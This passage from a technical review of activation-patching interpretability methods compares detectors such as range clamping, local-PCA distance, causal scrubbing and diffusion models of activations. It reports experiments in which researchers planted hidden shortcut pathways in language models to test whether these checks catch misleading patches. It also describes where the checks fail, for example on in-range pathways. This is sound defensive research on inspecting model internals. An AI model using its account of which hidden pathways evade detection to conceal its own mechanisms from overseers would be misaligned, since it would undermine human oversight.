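| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

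The nearest-neighbour distance does about as badly as the local-PCA distance, and their results range from 0.20 to 0.62. In most rows, successful patches that worked through a planted pathway were closer to natural states than other successful patches. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the score would not give a usable detector because the direction of the error varies across models and tasks.

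The same distances score much higher if the test includes failed interventions. For silent pathways on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, the local-PCA distance scores 0.77 at finding pathway-dominated interventions among all interventions, but 0.22 at finding wrong-mechanism successes. Researchers who include failures when validating a detector could therefore choose one that misleads them on the successful patches they go on to interpret.

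Mahalanobis distance and Algorithm 1 each give inconsistent results. Mahalanobis distance scores 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 small but only 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. Algorithm 1 scores from 0.23 to 0.87 and falls below 0.5 on in-range pathways in six of the eight rows.

Range clamping does well on every visible family. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, since clamping a silent unit to zero is almost the same as switching it off, which is how the label is obtained. The hijack and distributed families are a slightly harder test because they use neurons that are also active on natural prompts. HPC-S, which clamps only neurons that are rarely active, scores just 0.51 to 0.77 on these two families.

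Clamping also provides information that the later layers' activations alone do not. A detector that only measures how far later MLP activations lie from their usual states scores 0.86 to 0.99 on visible pathways among all interventions, but 0.57 to 0.94 among successful ones. Unusual activity often has little to do with the answer, which can be seen by rerunning the model without that activity.

The informative test is on in-range pathways, where range clamping scores 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. It sometimes beats guessing, perhaps because the planted signal stays within a neuron's range over all prompts, while the detector uses the narrower range for one answer. Local projection scores higher, from 0.73 to 0.85, except on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scores 0.48 and no detector is reliably better than guessing. Only 6 of the 24 configurations for that task and model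 had enough wrong-mechanism successes to count.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, range clamping scores 0.94 on in-range pathways in the agreement task and projection does no better, but this result comes from only two configurations. On the gender task, both methods score close to chance.

The scores vary considerably around their averages. On visible pathways in the GPT-2 gender task, pooling the interventions from all configurations lowers the score for range clamping from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Some of this drop may come from the pooling itself, which uses ranks within each configuration. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the score for range clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. The advantage of range clamping over local-PCA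 distance on visible pathways is more reliable, at least 0.26 for every task, family and seed in the three larger models.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

The DAS objective does not favour the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways and measured how many of DAS's successes were pathway-dominated. The table covers the visible families.

| Model | Gender: success rate | Gender: pathway-dominated successes | Agreement: success rate | Agreement: pathway-dominated successes |
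|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 62–69% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 72–76% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 67–72% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 30–38% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, DAS relied on the planted pathways for 81% to 100% of its successes. It used them less for agreement, where Liu and Chen describe the model's own signal as strong, although the share grew in the larger models. In-range pathways dominated only 6% to 38% of its successes. These shares depend on the planted pathways' strength, which Liu and Chen did not vary. They set it so that overshooting the natural range by one standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3, or by about 30 before clipping for in-range pathways.

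Training on a model without pathways does not fully protect against them. After Liu and Chen added the pathways, directions that DAS had learned from the unmodified models still produced many pathway-dominated gender successes, from 31% to 77% depending on the model and the family. These patches were scaled by up to a factor of four, which helps push the state past the units' thresholds.

In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen added a training penalty that grows as later MLP activations move away from their usual states for the intended answer. Grant and colleagues' training loss instead pulls the patched state itself towards natural ones. With visible pathways on the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes dominated by the pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. So a direction that used the model's own mechanism worked nearly as well, but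 DAS without the penalty had found the shortcut, which succeeded more often by 6 to 11 percentage points.

This experiment used one site and one pathway layer. It also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because none of the unpenalised DAS successes on them at that site were pathway-dominated.

### Restricted DAS

Restricted DAS tests for false successes. It trains a direction orthogonal to both the 32 directions in which the site's natural activations vary most and the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model. If the model's own signal lies entirely in the excluded directions, any remaining success must come from something other than that signal.

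With visible pathways on the gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples. The pathway-dominated share of these successes was 100% in GPT-2 small, nearly 100% in Qwen2.5-7B, 92% to 98% in Pythia-6.9B and 76% to 89% in Pythia-1.4B. But in Qwen2.5-7B, only 6 or 7 of the 24 configurations for each family produced any success.

On the agreement task, a success of restricted DAS does not by itself prove that a patch is misleading. Restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples in the Pythia models, but pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of those successes. The model's own information about singular and plural probably extends beyond the 33 excluded directions, so restricted DAS can still find some of it.

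The penalty helped much less here than with ordinary DAS, because the natural route was unavailable and the penalty could not redirect training towards it. On the gender task, it lowered the success rate from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways, but only from 52.5% to 41% for silent ones and from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones. Of the remaining successes, 92% to 100% were still pathway-dominated.

### Models without planted pathways

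Liu and Chen then applied range clamping to the unmodified models. They added indirect object identification as a third task for all except Pythia-1.4B. Without planted pathways there are no labels, so they counted how many successful interventions had an HPC score above 1.

At most 0.8% of successes exceeded this limit in any model and task for whole-state patches, average-difference patches and DAS, including DAS mixed with random directions. For whole-state patches, the figure was 0.0% in every model and task.

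Restricted DAS rarely succeeds in unmodified models when it excludes 32 high-variance directions. It succeeds more often when it excludes only the first of these and the ordinary DAS direction, as in the next table.

| Model | Task | Average success rate | Successes | HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | gender | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | agreement | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | indirect object | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
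| Qwen2.5-7B | gender | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | agreement | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | indirect object | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

None of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B exceeded the limit. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the model's genuine signal extends beyond a few directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' earlier argument about distributed representations.

In Qwen2.5-7B, about 32% of the agreement successes exceeded the limit. Excluding four high-variance directions instead of one gave nearly the same result (47 of 155 successes). All the flagged cases come from one site, the final token at layer 20, and so from only three random seeds. At that site, no whole-state or average-difference patch exceeded the limit, and ordinary DAS did so in 2 of 808 successes. The flagged patches drove neurons beyond their usual range on natural prompts, but none of these neurons is normally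 off.

Liu and Chen are right to call these cases only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes. An HPC score above 1 does not mean that clamping the neurons changes the answer. If a typical margin is 3, and clamping lowers a patched margin from 9 to 4, HPC is about 1.7 but the model still gives the same answer. The flagged patches also had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site, so some may just drive the model's normal mechanism too hard. Reporting how often clamping reverses the answer would help separate the two explanations.

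Clamping is also an intervention, and later components can respond to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that oppose an earlier neuron's signal in ordinary runs. When the researchers weakened the signal, the opposition shrank roughly in proportion, so the rest of the model appeared to repair the damage. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, one such neuron's contribution to the margin on true-or-false questions rose from −5.7 to 8.7 when they strongly reversed the signal. Such responses would make clamping underestimate how much the original answer depended on the clamped neurons. Liu and Chen warn that compensation in later layers can also lead to an overestimate.

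### What the check can miss

Liu and Chen tested the limit of 1 on known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. Depending on the model and task, it detected 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The results for unmodified models would therefore look almost the same whether none or all of the successes relied on unnatural combinations of in-range neurons.

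This can happen even when the AUROC is good. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, range clamping ranked in-range cases well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but only 1.5% of those cases exceeded the limit. Their scores were higher than those of other successes but still small compared with a natural margin.

The planted pathways cannot show how often hidden pathways arise through ordinary training. They are also hidden only relative to the benchmark prompts and might activate on other text. Liu and Chen estimate natural ranges from the same templates they patch, so a neuron value that is common elsewhere in English can count as unusual. A separate set of natural prompts would be a stricter reference. In the two largest models, they checked only every second MLP layer after the patch.

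The clamps apply only to MLP neurons at the final token, so HPC can miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions, unless the pathway also drives those neurons out of range. This matters because the learned directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied in unmodified models often acted through attention. They add that a patch along one such direction need not be unusually large, because the change it makes is never larger than the full difference between the two runs.

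## Checking whether activations at different layers and positions could occur together

Range clamping and measuring distances at the patched site can both miss a patch that combines activations from different places, such as a subject from one sentence and a verb from another. To check a combination, a researcher must first decide which activations to include, and a transformer's structure narrows that choice.

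### Which activations have to fit together

The residual stream at all positions of one layer forms a complete cut, meaning that earlier layers can affect the model's output only through it. So if a researcher patches the residual stream at one position of layer 10, a mismatch with the other positions of layer 10 can affect the model's next token, but a mismatch with layer 9 cannot. If the researcher instead patches the output of an attention head or MLP layer, the copied output also has to fit the rest of the residual stream at its own position.

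The layers below the patch matter once the model generates more than one token. The model processes each new token from the bottom layer up, and below layer 10 the token attends to earlier positions that still hold base values. Its activation at layer 10 then carries information about the base prompt, while the earlier positions at that layer hold source vectors. So even copying all of layer 10, which fully determines the first new token, produces a hybrid state from the second token on. A study that scores longer answers therefore needs to check more than the patched layer.

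### Comparing a patched state with a natural counterpart

If a patch is supposed to turn a singular subject into a plural one, the result should resemble the state that the model computes on a real prompt with a plural subject. Grant and colleagues use such natural counterparts to test three methods:

- For mean-difference patching, the counterpart is the vector that Llama-3-8B-Instruct computes when a prompt really has the intended arrangement. The comparison covers 100 contexts and four token positions.
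- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from a small number of learned features. The counterpart is the original vector, and the test uses 2,000 of them from layer 25 of the same model.
- For Boundless DAS, the counterpart is a natural vector in which every variable has the value that the patch should give it. This test uses 1,000 patched vectors from a 7-billion-parameter model.

They measure the gap with the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least average distance one has to move the patched vectors to turn them into the natural ones. In its simplest form, for N vectors of each kind, it is

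EMD = min over pairings π of (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥ_π(i)‖

where hᵢ is a natural vector and ĥ_π(i) is the patched vector paired with it. With all three methods, the EMD was larger than the EMD between two sets of natural vectors. Grant and colleagues add that this does not make the methods invalid.

The EMD ignores context because it pairs vectors in whatever way minimizes the total distance between them. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts and replaces each run's whole vector with one from another run, using every vector once. The set of patched vectors is then identical to the natural set, so the EMD is zero even though every vector is in the wrong run. The distance between each patched vector and its own counterpart, which they also report, avoids this problem but still covers only one site.

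Counterparts can also test a combination of positions if a researcher finds a prompt that matches all of them. The name-order experiment in GPT-2 small is a good candidate. Its base prompt was "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", and the patch made the Name Movers attend to John. They should also attend to John in the real prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a book to". The two prompts share their first sentence, so all vectors up to the end of that sentence are identical. Any mismatch must be in the second sentence, where the patched run still has "John" as the giver. A researcher could test the combination that the original experiment relied on by comparing the Name Movers' attention and outputs in the two runs.

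Some patches have no counterpart in the stated distribution, such as the mixed movie review when that distribution contains only consistent reviews. The researcher then has to widen the distribution or accept that this check does not apply.

### Training patches to resemble their counterparts

A counterpart can also serve as a training target. The counterfactual-latent (CL) loss penalises a patched vector ĥ for differing from its counterpart in position or direction:

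L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Here h_CL is the average of natural vectors that have the intended values. Grant and colleagues added this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual objective of Boundless DAS. Because the task involves continuous quantities, the existing dataset contained few suitable counterparts, so they generated a new token sequence for each intervention. With small weights, the EMD fell while IIA stayed about the same.

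They then tried a version that applies the loss only to the directions DAS has assigned to a variable. They tested it on artificial vectors with sixteen noise dimensions and two meaningful features, one with two values and one with five, which gave ten classes. Training on behaviour alone gave an EMD of 0.032 along the two features and an IIA of 0.997. Training on the CL loss alone reduced the EMD to 0.007, with an IIA of 0.9988. So in this task many directions satisfied the behavioural objective about equally well, and the CL loss selected ones that kept the patched vectors closer to natural ones.

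To see whether this helps on new data, they split eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group. They trained a classifier and an alignment on one group, then tested the alignment on the other. Alignments trained with the CL loss did better in this test than those trained with the behavioural loss. Across 30 training runs, a larger EMD in training correlated with lower accuracy on the other group (R² = 0.73).

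The slope is −0.34, so an increase of 0.025 in EMD, the difference between the two methods above, would go with a loss of about 0.9 percentage points in IIA. The 30 runs mix three training objectives, which may differ in other ways. The regression errors are also strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may have a large influence. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small classifier with features that the researchers designed.

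The CL loss also relies on an average, which can lack a property that all the averaged states share. In the small ReLU network, the average of two natural class-A states did not belong to class A. Selecting the counterparts also requires a hypothesis. If the hypothesis omits a variable that the model uses, h_CL averages over that variable, and training moves the patched vector towards a mixture of states with different values of it.

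### Resampling under a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing restricts which activations a test may combine. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the model computes, then replaces each part's activation with one from a different prompt for which that part should compute the same value. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

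The prompt "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are". Suppose the hypothesis is that attention head A moves the subject's grammatical number from the subject's vector S to the last token, and that nothing else matters. The output depends on A and the rest of the model, and A depends on S and its other inputs. This gives a tree with three leaves (S, A's other inputs, and the rest of the model), each of which can receive a different prompt.

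| Part of the tree | What the hypothesis requires | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| S, which feeds A | a plural subject | "The dogs near the river" |
| other inputs to A | nothing | "The king near the door" |
| everything that bypasses A | nothing | "The teacher near the window" |

The researcher computes A from the first two sources, then computes the output from A and the third source. The result combines three prompts, none of which is the original.

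Two later papers describe causal scrubbing in opposite ways. Liu and Chen write that it resamples activations to keep tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that introduce divergent representations on purpose. The tree explains the disagreement, because each resampled activation is marginally natural, but how well the activations fit together depends on the hypothesis.

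A made-up example illustrates how much the restriction can help. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every real prompt. Each is +1 for a plural subject or −1 for a singular one, plus a noun-specific Gaussian value with a standard deviation of 0.3. A later neuron activates if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1, so it is off on every real prompt. If x₁ comes from a plural prompt and x₂ from a singular one, the neuron activates about 99% of the time. If both come from plural prompts with different nouns, it activates about 0.9% of the time. Restricting the resampling to prompts that agree on number therefore prevents most of the unnatural activations, but x₁ and x₂ can still come from different nouns.

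This does not protect the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant. If they also carry the subject's number, scrubbing them often makes the two copies contradict each other, and performance falls. This is the intended result when the model uses the second copy on ordinary prompts. But performance can also fall when the second copy affects the output only in unnatural states, as with the earlier function x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)², whose second term is zero on all natural inputs. The test would then reject an explanation that is complete for ordinary prompts.

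A hypothesis can also pass for the wrong reason. If scrubbing raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average stays the same even though the output changes on every prompt. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs prompt by prompt reveals these changes.

### Learned models of activations

A hypothesis-free alternative is to learn what natural activations look like and score patched ones against that. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream vectors from web text. During training, they mix a real vector z₀ with random noise ε,

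z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

and the network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the real vector to the noise. Following this prediction backwards from pure noise generates new activations. Starting from an altered activation with some noise added pulls it towards the natural ones.

The generated vectors are realistic by the measures that Luo and colleagues used. One measure is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. In the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for samples from the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. The distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22.

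Across several tasks, correcting altered activations also gave more fluent text for the same strength of the steered concept. In one example, a strongly steered Llama model with 8 billion parameters continued a sentence about government plans with a number that had a very long run of zeros. After correction, and with even stronger steering, it wrote about a 1,000-kilometre railway line.

The diffusion model takes one vector at a time as input, from one token position and one layer. A variant covers all 16 layers of the smaller Llama model, but its input is still a single vector, along with its layer number, so it learns 16 separate distributions and nothing about which vectors occur together. A whole vector copied from a source run therefore gets the same score in the patched run as in the source run. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens at once to capture structure across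 positions. They also suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but do not test this.

Repairing a patch with such a model may also remove the information that the patch was meant to transfer. The more noise the researcher adds, the more the model can change the vector. A repaired patch is a new intervention, so the researcher has to measure its effect separately.

### A flag for unusual patches, and how to set its threshold

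*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for analysing reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models. The library includes a simpler check for a single site. When a researcher swaps a component's activation between a preferred and a rejected answer, the library can compute the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation from clean data. It labels a distant patch harmless if the effect on the score is small and pernicious if the effect is large.

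The size of a patch's effect cannot show whether the patched activations could occur together. Judging by effect size would class the patch in the small ReLU network as pernicious, even though it flipped the answer through an ordinary unit. It would also miss a mismatch between positions, because a component's output copied whole from a real answer should seldom look unusual on its own.

Any threshold for the flag has to depend on the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data in D dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √(2D). The two reward models that Nadaf studied have 4,096-dimensional activations, so a typical natural vector would lie at a distance of about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A threshold of 3 or 4, which is reasonable for a single number, would flag every natural vector. A safer threshold is a high percentile of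 the distances of natural vectors not used to fit the covariance matrix.

Nadaf evaluated each reward model on about 695 pairs of answers. With one vector per answer, that gives about 1,390 vectors, too few for a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions to have an inverse. The distance would therefore be undefined unless the researcher first reduced the dimensions or regularised the matrix.

### Whether any prompt produces the state

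The strictest check asks whether a prompt exists that produces the altered state exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study this for steering, which adds a vector v to the activations at every position:

h̃ᵢ = F(h̃₁, …, h̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + λv

The function F computes the activation at position i from the steered activations before it and the current token sᵢ, and λ sets the strength.

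The intuition is a counting argument. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so it has finitely many natural states, which are isolated points in a continuous space. At the first position, a steered state can equal a natural one only if λv is the difference between two of these points. A random vector has zero probability of meeting this condition.

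In practice, researchers usually compute a steering vector as the difference between two average activations rather than choosing it at random. Mishra and colleagues extend the injectivity proof of Nikolaou and colleagues to such vectors. The proof still works because the steering vector also depends smoothly on the weights, so it is enough to construct weights for which the steered state of one prompt differs from the natural state of another. They also prove that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one position, the match almost surely fails at the next position.

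Mishra and colleagues' construction assumes that the two sets of prompts behind the steering vector contain prompts of different lengths, and that no position has the same token throughout either set. They say this holds for all practical sets, but it fails for the templates common in patching studies, where every prompt has the same length and begins with "The". Chat formats also repeat the same tokens at fixed positions. An exact match would still be a remarkable coincidence in these cases, but this proof does not rule it out.

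The experiments used three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, two steering vectors and ten prompts for each vector. The inversion algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered activations. This is weak confirmation, because the only candidates at the first position are the single tokens in the vocabulary, and the algorithm assumes a prompt of the same length as the original.

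When Mishra and colleagues chose the token with the closest activation at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. But the model gave its ordinary, unsteered answer to that prompt, so the closest prompt did not reproduce the effect of steering. Distance between whole vectors seems to reflect mostly which words are present, so a small distance does not guarantee similar behaviour.

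They also tried longer prompts that began with 1 to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often behaved as if steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Part of that distance may come from the length of the prefix rather than its content, which could be tested with a prefix of the same length containing unrelated examples. The result shows that a prompt can produce the steered behaviour. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about exact internal states, because different states can lead to the same output.

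### Reaching a state from continuous inputs

The answer reverses if the input vectors can be chosen freely and need not come from tokens. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the common type of transformer, which normalises the input to each attention and MLP layer, can then reach any state.

Such a layer computes g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x, where LN is the normalisation. To reach a target y, we need an x with

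x = y − f(LN(x))

Normalised vectors have bounded length, so the length of f(LN(x)) is at most some M for all x. The right-hand side therefore maps a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, which is the required x. The same argument covers all token positions at once and can be repeated layer by layer down to the embeddings. Without the normalisation and the added x, attention and MLP layers do not in general have such an x for every y.

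For activation patching, this means that for any hybrid layer, some sequence of input vectors produces that layer and everything above it exactly. These vectors need not be token embeddings. To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab found inputs for which the last layer of GPT-2 decodes to a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model's training. They stress that the result does not carry over to ordinary prompts.

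Neither version of the existence question separates good patches from bad ones, because every patched layer passes when inputs can be continuous and almost every partial patch fails when they must be real tokens. A useful test has to measure how close the nearest prompt comes to producing the patched activations, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

If the prompt distribution is small and explicitly stated, a researcher can check by brute force whether the patched activations could occur together. Liu and Chen's gender task combines 40 nouns, 20 places and 12 verbs, giving 9,600 prompts. A researcher can run a small model on all of them, find the prompt whose vectors are closest to the patched layer at all positions together, and compare that distance with the distances between neighbouring natural prompts. Because raw distances mostly reflect the words in the prompts, it would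 be better to compare what the next layer's attention heads read from the vectors.

### A matched-versus-mismatched test

A classifier could learn which activations belong together directly. The following is a proposal, not a report of an experiment.

1. Choose two sites that later layers read together, such as two positions of the patched layer.
2. Record the activations a and b at these sites on many prompts. Pairs from the same prompt are matched.
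3. Make mismatched pairs by combining a from one prompt with b from another.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then apply it to pairs from patched runs.

Both kinds of pair contain the same values of a and the same values of b, so the classifier cannot succeed by looking at either site alone. With equal numbers of each kind, the log odds that an ideal classifier assigns to "matched" are

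log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This is zero if the sites are independent and negative if the pair is less likely than it would be under independence. In the earlier example of two Gaussian activations with a correlation of 0.95, the natural pair (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.3, or odds of almost 10 to 1 in favour of a match. The patched pair (1.5, −1.5) scores −41.6. A model that scores each activation separately gives both pairs the same total.

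The main danger is a classifier that works too well. Since each vector retains the exact earlier tokens, a powerful classifier could learn to recognise a different noun or place name and would reject nearly every patch, including harmless ones. Several controls would help:

- The mismatched training pairs should come from prompts that differ only in the variable under study, and the test prompts should use new words.
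- The classifier should see only what later layers read, for example the keys and values that attention heads compute from each vector.
- Copying the entire layer should score as matched, because all its vectors then come from one prompt.
- Patches between two prompts with the same value of the variable, such as two plural subjects, show how much mismatch comes from unrelated details.

A low score would still not prove that a patch misleads. The score has to predict something about the mechanism, and planted pathways could test whether it does. Liu and Chen's pathways respond to the vector at the final token, so they would not directly test a mismatch between positions. A better benchmark would plant an attention head that responds only when the vectors at two positions do not match, then test whether the classifier gives lower scores to successful patches that depend on this head than to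 other successful patches.

Testing activations in pairs can also miss combinations of three or more that never occur naturally. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, their product is always +1, and any two of them take all four combinations equally often. Every pair then looks independent. If a patch flips one of the three, each pair of values still occurs naturally, but the product becomes −1, which never happens without patching. A classifier that receives all three activations can detect this, though it needs more data as the number of sites grows.

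| Check | What it compares | Applied to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural counterpart | a patched vector and a real one with the intended values | mean-difference patches, autoencoders, DAS | mismatch with other positions, unless the comparison includes them |
| counterfactual-latent loss | the same, as a training target | DAS | variables that the hypothesis omits |
| causal scrubbing | performance before and after resampling | hybrids of several prompts | errors that cancel in the average |
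| diffusion model of activations | one vector and natural vectors in its layer | steering | any mismatch between sites |
| Mahalanobis flag | one activation and clean data | component patches in reward models | any mismatch between sites |
| exact prompt search | a full state and the states of real prompts | steering | the difference between harmless and harmful mismatches |
| matched-versus-mismatched classifier | activations at two or more sites | proposal only | combinations larger than those it receives |
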